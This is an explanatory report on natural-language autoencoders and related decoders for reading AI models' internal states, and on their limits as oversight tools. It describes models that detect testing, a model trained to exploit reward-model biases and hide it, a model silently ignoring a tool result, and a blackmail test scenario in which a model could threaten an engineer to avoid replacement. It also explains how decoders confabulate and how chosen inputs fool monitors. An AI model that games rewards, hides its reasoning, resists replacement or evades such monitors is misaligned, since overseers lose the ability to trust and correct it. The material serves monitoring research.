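Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves better when it detects that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to look for signs of such detection in Opus 4.6. They decoded the states at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had another model check whether any description indicated that a test was under way. They flagged the conversation if at least one description did.

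Two of 50 ordinary coding conversations were flagged, both about designing tests, and the researchers treated this 4% as the approximate noise floor. More than 5% of conversations were flagged in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a suspicion. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives figures of 26% for a common set of coding problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions, and less than 1% for real conversations with Claude.

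The percentages are the share of conversations flagged, not a measure of how strongly the model believes it is being tested. They depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough to flag a conversation. If one description in 1,000 were a false alarm, this rule would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations. Comparisons between settings are more reliable because the same rule applies to each. When the researchers rewrote eleven evaluations to look more like ordinary use, the share of flagged conversations fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences could be noise.

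They also pushed the model's states towards or away from the states it has when a prompt tells it it is being tested. The share of flagged conversations rose and fell as expected in all six evaluations they tried. This shows that the verbalizer responds to such changes in the state, but not that the model really suspected a test in every unmodified conversation the verbalizer flagged.

The method can miss suspicions too. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, it wrote about its suspicions more often than the descriptions revealed them. Even tokens next to the written suspicion had descriptions that did not mention it, so the small sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand does not fully explain the misses.

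### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who does not know what is wrong with a model. The test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For example, it put chocolate into recipes because it had learned that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate.

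The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, it had to discover that the model's odd behaviours all came from knowing about documented flaws in reward models and exploiting them. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, decoded the model's internal states and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". Without access to the model's training data, agents succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs when they had the decoded descriptions and in less than 3% when they had other tools.

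The autoencoder's training data did not include the invented documents either. But its verbalizer and reconstructor started as copies of the misaligned model, so they had already learned about the Oxford study. When a description mentioned the study, that detail may have come partly from the verbalizer's own weights, as sometimes seems to happen with activation oracles. Such a clue is still useful to an auditor who only wants to know what a model has learned, but it is less reliable evidence of what the model was representing when it wrote a particular recipe.

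When the agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they did well with search alone, and the descriptions gave no advantage. The descriptions also did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents connect a behaviour to its cause.

### Cost and choice of layer

Most of the compute goes to training two full language models together. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 processor-hours, compared with 10 for the oracle, though the oracle was for a smaller model. Running the verbalizer also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for each state. Decoding every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating around 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical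 for anything longer. They also cannot apply the method to every token while a large model is training.

An overseer therefore has to choose which tokens to decode, and the designer has to choose a layer. In the audit, an autoencoder trained just before the middle layer produced descriptions that mentioned reward models. Descriptions from one trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often mentioned specific biases, such as the preference for chocolate. The choice of layer may also explain why the rabbit experiment worked only half the time. Earlier research had located the layer where Claude Haiku 3.5 plans the rhyme. Replacing the state at that layer with one rebuilt from the edited description consistently changed the rhyme to "mouse", but the same replacement had no effect in Opus 4.6.

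Bazzani and Mossing reduced the dependence on one layer by giving the verbalizer states from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, although the reconstructor still had to rebuild only one. This made the verbalizer better at revealing secret words and concepts that were easier to read in earlier layers. They also added a summary of the states at earlier tokens and, near the end of training, a reward for accurate claims. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests.

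To use less compute, they averaged the states of neighbouring tokens and decoded the average. The best number of tokens to average depends on what an overseer is looking for. A secret word appeared mainly at the start of the model's response, so averaging over more tokens diluted it. When the model had invented a result because a tool was broken, signs of this appeared throughout the invented passage, so averaging over more tokens helped until the window extended beyond it.

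*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that autoencoders trained on one model also worked on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with little loss in FVE. A company may therefore not need to train a new autoencoder each time it updates its model, and could use the same one to compare the model before and after an update.

### When better reconstruction stops helping

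Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether the descriptions reveal information that a model has but does not report. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess the age group or native language of a text's author, or the period in which a book was written. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own states than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a stronger model may not need the descriptions for this.

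Their results also show the limits of training for reconstruction. Scores on every test improved greatly in the first 100 of 500 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details which help rebuild the state may displace information more useful to an auditor.

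In one test, they asked whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Scores hardly changed after the first 100 steps, and changing the method did not help. The states may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing cite later work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods for reading internal states, including natural-language autoencoders, predicted the effects of changing a prompt no better than a reader who had only the transcript. An overseer who wants to know whether the refund assistant would have paid without the photo may do better to remove the photo and run the assistant again.

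## Testing whether a written description of an internal state is true

Suppose a decoder describes the refund assistant's state as "the toothbrush is rusty, and the customer may be lying". The company can check the rust against the customer's message and photo, but it has no record of whether the assistant's state represented the customer as possibly lying. Researchers have therefore mostly tested descriptions' claims about the text a model has read. Many of these claims are false. Fluent but false claims are called confabulations, and the way natural-language autoencoders are trained does little to prevent them.

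### How often descriptions are wrong

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the claims it could check in the resulting descriptions, compared them with the text and sorted them by how specific they were. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, one description correctly said that a text concerned Korean historical records, but it also mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that did not appear in the text. Most false claims, including this one, were at least loosely related to the text.

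The researchers also decoded the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim about the final token was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of earlier tokens. They therefore read descriptions for themes and trust a detail more when it recurs. This is sensible, but repetition is not independent confirmation, because neighbouring states have much in common and the same verbalizer describes them all. Reading for themes is also little help to an overseer who needs an exact detail, such as whether the assistant has represented an amount as $30 or $300.

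Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic has released for open models. A judge model compared each claim with the text and classed between 76% and 93% of claims as either contradicted or unsupported by it. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of false claims may be lower.

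One text gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the text was about someone's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. Descriptions like this still contain a lot of information, since a model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates about 97% to 99% of the time.

In Anthropic's runs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders for three open models and found that confabulation increased as reconstruction improved. The correlation between reconstruction and an index of unsupported claims and writing defects was between 0.78 and 0.96. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because any two quantities that rise over a training run will be correlated, but neither group found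 that better reconstruction reduces it.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false claims

We might expect training to weed out false claims, since wrong information should lead the reconstructor to the wrong state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But the pattern was noisy in individual texts, so they consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

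*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the state. The description can still be wrong about what the state does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï distinguishes identification, which means matching a description to the right state, from discrimination, which means telling a true description of a state from a false one. An overseer needs discrimination, but training rewards only identification.

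In one of Denamganaï's examples, a description of a conversation about trademark compliance makes nine claims. A language model changed only the word "trademark" to "copyright", so that one claim became false and the other eight stayed the same. To score such changes, he runs both versions through the reconstructor and measures the angle between each rebuilt state and the real one.

The reconstructor already misses the real state by about 22 degrees on average. Changing one word moves the rebuilt state by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. The new error is therefore roughly

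√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

and false claims of this kind did increase the error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Light rewording that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. The reconstruction score thus penalises a true description in new words more than a false one in the original words.

The full experiment used 40 conversations. Denamganaï compared each original description with eight descriptions of other conversations, and the original scored higher in all 320 comparisons. When he compared it with versions that differed in one claim, it scored higher only 60.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the 95% confidence interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47% to 73%. Swapping words without deliberately changing a claim gave results between 48% and 51%, so the reconstructor may slightly favor the original claims. The test was also easier than real oversight,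 because the scoring used the real state, which a human overseer never sees.

A serious weakness of the experiment is that it assumes the original description is true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of claims from the autoencoder released for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, were unsupported or contradicted. If the original claim was false, the experiment compared two false claims, and no scoring method could do better than chance. The 60.2% may therefore partly reflect the verbalizer's mistakes. The small angles are a problem either way, because if changing a claim barely changes the reconstruction, training does little to make the verbalizer's claims accurate.

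In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto measures this dependence for each claim. Let r(z) be the quality of the reconstruction from description z, scaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If z′ is the same description with only claim c changed to a false alternative, then

grounding of c = r(z) − r(z′)

A claim is grounded if this drop exceeds a chosen threshold. The released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B had an average reconstruction score of 0.84, but only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims that Dingeto tested were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.02, the share was 4%.

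The true share is probably higher, because the method is not very sensitive. In a control test, the method recovered a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. The edits also have to be precise. When another model wrote them, it often changed surrounding words too, which made about seven times as many claims look grounded.

A description's score depends far more on its general meaning than on its specific facts. Paraphrasing the description kept 89% of the score, while hiding all the content words left only 4%. Probes were also about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts from the states as at recovering the general topic. Many of the details a verbalizer gets wrong may therefore be missing from the state, in which case a better verbalizer couldn't supply them and an accurate description would have to leave them out.

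Denamganaï also cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who changed the warm-start summaries to make implausible claims. After training, the resulting verbalizer had an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for a normal one. A judge model rated only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal verbalizer. Two verbalizers can thus have almost the same FVE but produce very different descriptions. Reinforcement learning also reduced the normal verbalizer's share of plausible claims, from 21% to 7.6%.

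The studies by Dingeto and Denamganaï each have a single author, and Denamganaï's is still a draft. Both examine only the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, so their exact figures may not hold for other autoencoders, such as the ones Anthropic uses on Claude.

### Whether the descriptions contain private codes

A false claim is more worrying if the reconstruction depends on it, because the verbalizer and reconstructor may then have developed a private code in which words carry information that differs from their ordinary meaning.

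Dingeto looked for such codes in a setting where he knew every correct answer. He trained small models on template stories, each with a name, place, object, activity and ending. He recorded the state after the name, place and object had appeared but before the activity and ending. He then trained a verbalizer and a reconstructor in the usual way.

In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. According to the description, she was at a market with a mirror, went on to paint, and found a shell. The description's reconstruction score was 0.94. The table shows how much the score fell when Dingeto changed each claim.

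| Claim in the description | True? | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Market | No | 0.10 |
| Mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Paint | No | 0.14 |
| Shell | No | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The clearest case is "paint". The story had not yet mentioned an activity, so the word cannot be a failed attempt to report one, and the reconstructor must have gotten some other information from it.

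Codes like this appeared in all five standard runs. To check that they were private, Dingeto scored the same descriptions with a separately trained reconstructor that had never seen the pair's output. With this reconstructor, only 8–23% of coded claims were grounded, down from 53–89%, while true claims stayed grounded.

Tests on full-sized autoencoders have found little sign of private codes:

| Study | What was tested | Result |
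|---|---|---|
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude autoencoders, with descriptions reordered, paraphrased or translated into French | Small loss of reconstruction, which did not grow during training |
| Denamganaï | Released Qwen autoencoder, with descriptions reworded by another model | Median loss of 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description |
| Dingeto | The same Qwen autoencoder, with descriptions paraphrased | 89% of the score remained |
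| Dingeto | Small models trained on template stories | Private codes in 5 of 5 runs |

The results for the Qwen autoencoder leave some doubt. Shuffling the words of a description caused a 15.2% loss in Denamganaï's test, so the reconstructor relies on word order, as any reader of English would to some extent. About 5% of the rewordings lost more than a quarter of the distance even though a judge model rated their meaning as unchanged, and nobody could tell which ones from the text.

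Paraphrasing cannot detect every code, so these results conflict less than they seem to. A paraphrase of the story about Mia would still mention a market and a mirror, so the code would survive. ARC's example, in which the colour of a burglar's coat carries a hidden message, works the same way. The low share of grounded claims in the Qwen autoencoder is better evidence against this kind of code, since a code works only if the reconstruction depends on it. But a test with such low sensitivity could miss some of these codes.

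The template stories may also encourage hidden codes. Every description there covered five items, but the state could contain at most three of them, so at least two could be used to encode other information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think their warm start prevented hidden codes early in training, but that enough training would probably produce them.

A false detail can also help the reconstructor without being a private code. For example, naming the wrong king from the right Korean dynasty still conveys the dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. A person with the same general knowledge could also infer the dynasty from the wrong name, but would be misled if they took the name as fact.

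### What a description adds to the text

Even a true description may only repeat what an overseer could have read in the conversation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li et al., 2025) examines whether decoders that describe activations in words convey information available only from inside the model. According to Denamganaï's summary, tests for these decoders could be solved from the input text alone, and the decoders often reported knowledge from their own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all their tests of how informative descriptions are. They use those tests to compare autoencoders with each other.

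Much of a good reconstruction can come from quoting the input. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer the states for 12 consecutive tokens, its descriptions quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also gave a reconstructor only the last 12 tokens, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64, while the complete system reached about 0.8.

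Denamganaï gives a general account of when access to internal states can help. Let π be a complete run of a model, including its weights, its input and everything it computes. Let A(π) be the set of claims that are true of that run, and X(π) what a monitor gets to read. If the monitor reads x, the claims it can settle are

A_X(x) = ⋂ { A(π′) : X(π′) = x }

A monitor can settle a claim if the claim is true of every possible run that would have looked the same to the monitor. Suppose a monitor reads only a refund conversation in which the customer reports rust. The monitor can settle the claim that the customer reported rust, because it is true of every run with that conversation. It can't settle the claim that the assistant suspects fraud, because both suspicious and unsuspicious assistants could have produced the same conversation. If the monitor also reads an internal state that only suspicious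 assistants produce, it can settle this claim too.

Giving a monitor the state as well as the conversation can therefore help only with claims that the conversation leaves open. On other claims, a monitor with only the state may do worse than one with only the conversation, since a state does not have to record every detail of the input. The definition limits what a monitor could work out in principle, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular decoder will find the answer.

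Denamganaï's experiment covers only claims that people can check against the conversation, such as whether it is about trademarks or copyright. He considers these the easy case for that reason. The results do not show whether descriptions of a model's plans or suspicions are more or less accurate.

Some evidence suggests that decoders can recover information that isn't in the text. Activation oracles named secret words that models had learned in training but never wrote. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe another case, in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the tool's result.

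The conversation shows the discrepancy but not how the model got 491. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. The researchers checked this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much different internal features contribute to an output. Features for an answer ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the tool's result did. This is a good use of the descriptions. They provided a specific hypothesis, which a different method then supported.

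Researchers can also create an internal state whose content they know. Denamganaï proposes changing a model's states but not the text, so that a monitor with only the text could do no better than chance. In a similar test, Bazzani and Mossing push Qwen3-8B's states towards one of 58 concepts while the model reads unrelated documents, then count how often the descriptions mention the concept. Scores kept improving for most of training. But altered states may differ from any that the model produces naturally, and noticing a planted concept is easier than describing a plan correctly. Finding out what a model really believes is a hard problem, known as eliciting latent knowledge.

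### Rewarding more accurate descriptions

Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce false claims by rewarding the verbalizer for true ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description against the text so far and several possible continuations. When they used this reward throughout training, false claims became rarer, but mainly because the descriptions became vaguer.

One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The standard verbalizer wrote about Korean clubs at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The verbalizer trained with the reward described an academic event, probably at a university, which is correct but much less informative.

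Bazzani and Mossing got better results by using the reward only for 50 extra steps after the normal 500. Accuracy improved substantially and vagueness rose only slightly, though the descriptions mentioned planted concepts less often. The reward still depends on what a judge can check in text, so it gives no credit for a correct claim about what the model suspects. Greater accuracy about the text may therefore not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

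Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction instead. In the standard method, the reconstructor makes a single guess at the state, and the lowest average error it can achieve for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the states that the description could refer to, each scaled to length 1. Suppose there are four equally likely states: (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), so the lowest possible error is 2. A description that correctly rules out the last two contains real information, but the average of the remaining two is still (0, 0). The error stays at 2, and the verbalizer earns nothing for being more specific.

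Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the state and has it use the description to remove the noise. Ruling out two of the four states now helps, because the noisy copy gives a hint about which of the other two is correct. The new descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones and had fewer unsupported or contradicted claims:

| Model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
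|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

Most claims still lacked support. Lek and colleagues also caution that the runs differed in other ways, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement.

Dingeto tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. Its score went up, but it had mostly learned to merge and rearrange sentences, and a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. In another test, a judge chose the most truthful of five generated descriptions. This reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%, because good descriptions were rare among the samples.

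### Training the model so that claims can be checked

Dingeto's own remedy is to train the model that people want to read, so that chosen content stays decodable from its states. He attaches small linear decoders to one layer and trains them together with the model to minimise

L_LM + w · L_D

L_LM is the model's usual error in predicting the next token, L_D is the decoders' error in predicting the chosen content, and w is the weight given to L_D. The correct answers come from the text itself, and the decoders read the state directly rather than through a written description, so there is no wording in which a code could be hidden. The model and the attached decoders could still adapt to each other, so Dingeto tests the result with new probes trained separately.

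This worked very well on the template stories. A new verbalizer correctly placed Mia in the forest with a compass, and changing any of these three claims lowered the reconstruction score by about 0.33. The verbalizer still invented an ending, which the state could not contain, but the reconstruction did not depend on it. None of the five runs developed private codes. The model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats, which means the model gave the correct next token about 0.1% less probability on average.

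Dingeto then applied the method to Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million weights, tiny by current standards. He trained it to keep information about whether each of 64 chosen words had occurred recently in a form that probes could decode. New probes detected these words with an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 in an ordinary version of the model. The training raised the model's prediction loss by about 0.01 nats, too small to distinguish from zero. With 512 words, the increase was 0.14 to 0.20 nats, or roughly 13% to 18% less probability for the correct token.

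The training target also matters. In the first attempt with 512 words, the attached decoders got a low error by always predicting that a word was absent, and new probes could decode nothing. A developer who looked only at the training error would have thought this attempt had succeeded. Giving more weight to the rare cases where a word was present fixed the problem.

Written descriptions benefited less than probes did. Of the words a new verbalizer named, 44% had occurred, compared with 6% for the ordinary model. A probe that found the same share of the words was right about 80% of the time. Dingeto therefore suggests using the verbalizer to propose claims and a probe to check them.

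Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. The score then fell about 87% less than it did with a random false word, so it was nearly useless as a warning. A separate probe could still distinguish true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.95, but on the ordinary model its AUC was 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Changing a description does not change the internal state that the probe reads, but the probe works only if the relevant content can be decoded from that state.

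The protection covers only the content chosen in advance. For words outside the list, probes did no better on the specially trained model than on the ordinary one, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.70 against random false words. A refund company could choose the amount owed, the item and the type of damage, but it would get no help with a problem it had not foreseen. The method also requires training, so the company could not add it to a finished model without training that model further. Most of the results come from single runs on small models, and none covers open-ended claims, such as why the assistant approved a refund.

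## Inputs chosen to mislead, and why being right on average is not enough

Most accuracy figures for decoders are averages over ordinary texts or images, but an attacker picks inputs for their effect. This difference mattered in Dingeto's experiment with swapped words, where the reconstruction score was almost no help in detecting false words chosen to keep it high. He edited finished descriptions, but someone who controls the photos or messages that a system processes can produce misleading readings in a similar way.

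### Average accuracy and the worst case

Suppose the refund company tests a decoder on 10,000 past claims and finds 10 wrong readings. The error rate is 1 in 1,000, and it will probably stay close to that for ordinary customers. But a fraudster who finds one of the photos that cause a wrong reading can send it with every new claim, and the decoder will be wrong every time. The test doesn't measure how hard it is to find such a photo.

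Random tests can also make a decoder look much safer than it is. Suppose a linear probe reads a state of 1,000 numbers and gives each one a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Changing one number by 0.01 shifts the probe's sum by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If all 1,000 numbers change by 0.01 in random directions, most of the shifts cancel out, and the total shift is typically about √1,000 × 0.001 ≈ 0.03. If every number instead changes in the direction that raises the sum, the total shift is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0.

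A shift of 0.03 hardly matters, but a shift of 1.0 can take the sum from 0.5 to −0.5, lowering the probability of damage from 62% to 38%. If the company tried 100,000 random changes of this size, the largest shift in the sum would typically be about 0.14, so the company might well conclude that the probe was safe.

For a state of n numbers, the aligned shift is √n times as large as a typical random one, or about 32 times for 1,000 numbers and 64 times for 4,096. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) derive a similar effect for a simple nonlinear network in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. They think the large number of inputs is one reason tiny changes to an image can alter both a network's answer and the explanation of that answer.

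The example assumes that someone can change the state directly. An attacker usually controls only the input, so they can produce only states that some input leads to. In image networks, this restriction has offered little protection.

### Five checkpoints and one blind spot

Frequent checkpoints are very effective against accidental faults. Suppose the refund assistant has five checkpoints, one each for the item, the damage, the policy, the amount and the payment, and each misses 10% of faults. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five miss the same fault is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

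The result depends heavily on that independence. Suppose 1% of faults have a feature that makes all five checkpoints miss them, while each checkpoint still misses 10% overall. Then about 1 in 100 faults gets through, which is 1,000 times as many. The company would not notice this by measuring each checkpoint separately, so it should also count how often all five miss the same fault.

An attacker who knows about the shared blind spot will send only inputs that fall into it, and all of them will get through. Adding a sixth checkpoint with the same blind spot would not stop any of them. Checkpoints that use the same decoder, or decoders trained on the same data, are especially likely to share blind spots.

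### Four ways in which a chosen input can do harm

A misleading input can affect the system, the decoder or the person who reads the result. The table shows four cases, each of which needs a different defence.

| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The input fools the system, and the reading correctly reports its mistake | An altered photo of a clean toothbrush gives the assistant the internal state for rust, and the decoder outputs "rust" |
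| The input fools only the decoder | The assistant's state represents a suspicious claim, but the decoder outputs "routine claim" |
| The state does not contain the relevant difference | Photos of a new and a broken toothbrush lead to the same state |
| The reading is correct, but a person misunderstands it | A map shows which pixels affect the score most, and the overseer thinks it shows where the damage is |

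### Correct readings of a system that is wrong

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) showed that a barely altered photograph can put a neural network in almost the same internal state as a completely different photograph. They took random pairs of photographs and altered the first in each pair to bring the network's state at a chosen layer as close as possible to its state for the second. They limited the change in any colour value to 10 levels out of 255, which people hardly notice.

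One experiment tested 100 pairs of photos at a late layer of Caffenet, an image classifier. Caffenet never assigned the altered photo to its original category, and in 95% of cases it assigned it to the category of the second photo. For the other networks tested, this figure was between 97% and 100%.

The internal states of the altered photos looked normal. Of all the images, an altered photo often had the state closest to that of the second photo, and in two statistical tests the altered photos' states resembled those of ordinary photos of the same kind. An overseer who looks for strange internal states would therefore probably miss them.

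Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed images from the states, using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. The reconstructions from late layers resembled the second photo. They were correct, because the network represented the altered photo as if it were the second one. Someone who saw only the reconstruction would have no reason to suspect the network's mistake, but anyone who compared the reconstruction with the input would notice it at once. The refund company should therefore show its overseers the customer's photo next to the reading.

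Checkpoints at several depths can also help. Reconstructions from earlier layers stayed closer to the original photo, so an early and a late reading of the same input might differ. An attacker could target an early layer instead, but the researchers had to allow larger changes to do this, which are easier to see.

Some attacks of this kind require no calculation. In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, could mistake an apple for an iPod if someone stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on it. A decoder that output "iPod" would have described CLIP's interpretation correctly.

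Since the decoder works in these cases, the remedy has to make the system itself harder to fool. The best-known method is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average error

E[L_θ(x, y)]

where x is an input and y the correct answer. Adversarial training minimises

E[max L_θ(x + δ, y)], where the maximum is over all changes δ in a set Δ

For each image, the training procedure searches for the allowed change that causes the largest error, then trains the network on the altered image.

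Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, report the accuracy of networks trained in both ways. They limited the change to each image to 3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, which range from 0 to 1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this limit would allow every colour value to change by about 2 levels out of 255.

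| Task | Training | Ordinary images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 categories | Ordinary | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 categories | Adversarial | 57.90% | 35.16% |
| 9 broad groups of animals | Ordinary | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| 9 broad groups of animals | Adversarial | 92.39% | 81.91% |

With 1,000 categories, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 18 percentage points, and the network still misclassified nearly two-thirds of the altered images. The result was much better with the nine broad groups, where ordinary accuracy fell by less than 6 points. The refund company might therefore be able to protect a coarse reading, such as whether an item is damaged, with less loss of accuracy than a detailed one. Adversarial training also takes more compute, because the search takes seven steps each time an image is used.

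These figures are from 2019 and concern image classifiers, so we can't use them to estimate what the same protection would require for a large language model. The protection also covers only the changes in Δ. A handwritten note changes some pixels a lot, so it far exceeds a limit that allows only small changes.

### Fooling only the decoder

Sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal state as a short list of labelled concepts, can be much easier to mislead than the model itself. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open language models. The tests replaced or added a single token in short texts, searching for the token that most changed the list of active concepts.

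In one test, researchers altered harmful instructions to Gemma2-9B. Only about 20% to 30% of the original strongest concepts were still among the strongest after the change. When the researchers instead tried to match the concepts of an unrelated, harmless text, a single token nearly doubled the overlap with that text. They could also manipulate more than 60% of the individual concepts they selected, and about 90% when they tried to switch a concept off.

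The model's own state seemed to change much less. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect broad properties of the texts, such as whether an instruction was harmful. On the altered texts, the probes missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than on the originals, and in several cases no more often. They also found that the model's short summaries of the altered texts rarely reflected the new token.

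This difference probably arises because a sparse autoencoder keeps only the concepts whose scores pass a cut-off. A small change in the state can move many scores across the cut-off without affecting a broad property such as harmfulness. But the probes don't prove that everything else in the state stayed the same. A new token may have changed some finer details, in which case part of the change in the list was correct.

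The lists were also unstable without an attack. When the researchers asked a language model to replace one word with a synonym, about 30% of the strongest concepts dropped off the list, although none of the individual concepts they were tracking switched on or off. An overseer should therefore be wary of reading much into small differences between two lists.

One defence is to read the same state with several different decoders. In these experiments, a harmfulness probe would still have caught most of the instructions whose concept lists had changed. But Li and colleagues were trying to fool only the autoencoder, and an attacker who knew about the probe would look for an input that misled both.

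The linear example shows roughly how much diversity can help. Suppose the overseer uses five probes, each with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and the signs of one probe's weights are unrelated to those of the others. A change to one number in the state that is harmful for one probe will often be harmless for another, so no change of 0.01 per number can shift all five readings by more than about 0.38 each, compared with 1.0 for a single probe. But 0.38 is still 12 times the typical random shift, so multiplying the probes' separate error rates would greatly overstate the protection.

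Results on image networks suggest that separately trained systems share some weaknesses. Sabour and colleagues altered images to fool one network and found that other networks misclassified an average of 54% of them, though usually not as the category the attack aimed for. An overseer who compares several systems may therefore learn more from a disagreement between them than from any single answer.

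Extra probes take little compute to run, but someone has to label training data for every property. Running several verbalizers would take far more compute, and if they all start as copies of the same model, they may make similar mistakes.

### Differences that the state does not contain

A system can be too insensitive as well as too sensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call an input an invariance-based adversarial example if it meets two conditions:

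G(x*) = G(x) and o(x*) ≠ o(x)

Here G is the part of the network that produces the state or scores, and o is the judgment of a person or another reliable authority. The two inputs mean different things, but the network treats them as the same.

To find such examples, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its final state contains as many numbers as the image. The first 1,000 are scores for the 1,000 categories, and only these determine its answer. The classifier loses no information, so each final state corresponds to exactly one image.

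Jacobsen and colleagues took the 1,000 scores from one photo and the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting images looked like the second photo but had exactly the same scores as the first. They could pair almost any content with any set of scores this way. The classifier's error rate of 29.5% was within the range of the ordinary networks they compared it with (24.7% to 30.4%). A standard network called ResNet-152 had the same weakness, although its scores matched only approximately.

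No decoder that reads only the 1,000 scores can distinguish these images, because the scores are the same for both. Better training would not help, but reading other parts of the network might. In the reversible network, the numbers that the classifier does not use still contain the missing information. In an ordinary network, an earlier layer may contain it.

The researchers blame the usual training objective, which rewards scores that predict the right category. Once a few features are enough for that, training does not push the network to include others. They illustrate this with points on two spheres in 100-dimensional space, with radii 1 and 10. A network learned to tell the spheres apart with 100% accuracy, yet moving a point from the inner sphere to the outer one could leave its answer unchanged.

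Their remedy adds a second classifier that tries to predict the category from the ignored numbers. The network is trained to make this classifier fail, which pushes information about the category into the scores. They prove that the scores then keep all of this information even when an adversary changes the data. The proof assumes that training removes the information from the ignored numbers completely and that the adversary's changes do not put any back. It also excludes cases in which the two sets of numbers reveal more about the category together than separately.

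Adversarial training can help with this problem too. In an ordinary network, Engstrom and colleagues could easily find two images that looked completely different but had nearly the same state in the second-to-last layer. In an adversarially trained network, they could bring one image's state close to another's only by changing the image far more than the limit used in training. Images with similar states in that network also looked similar to people.

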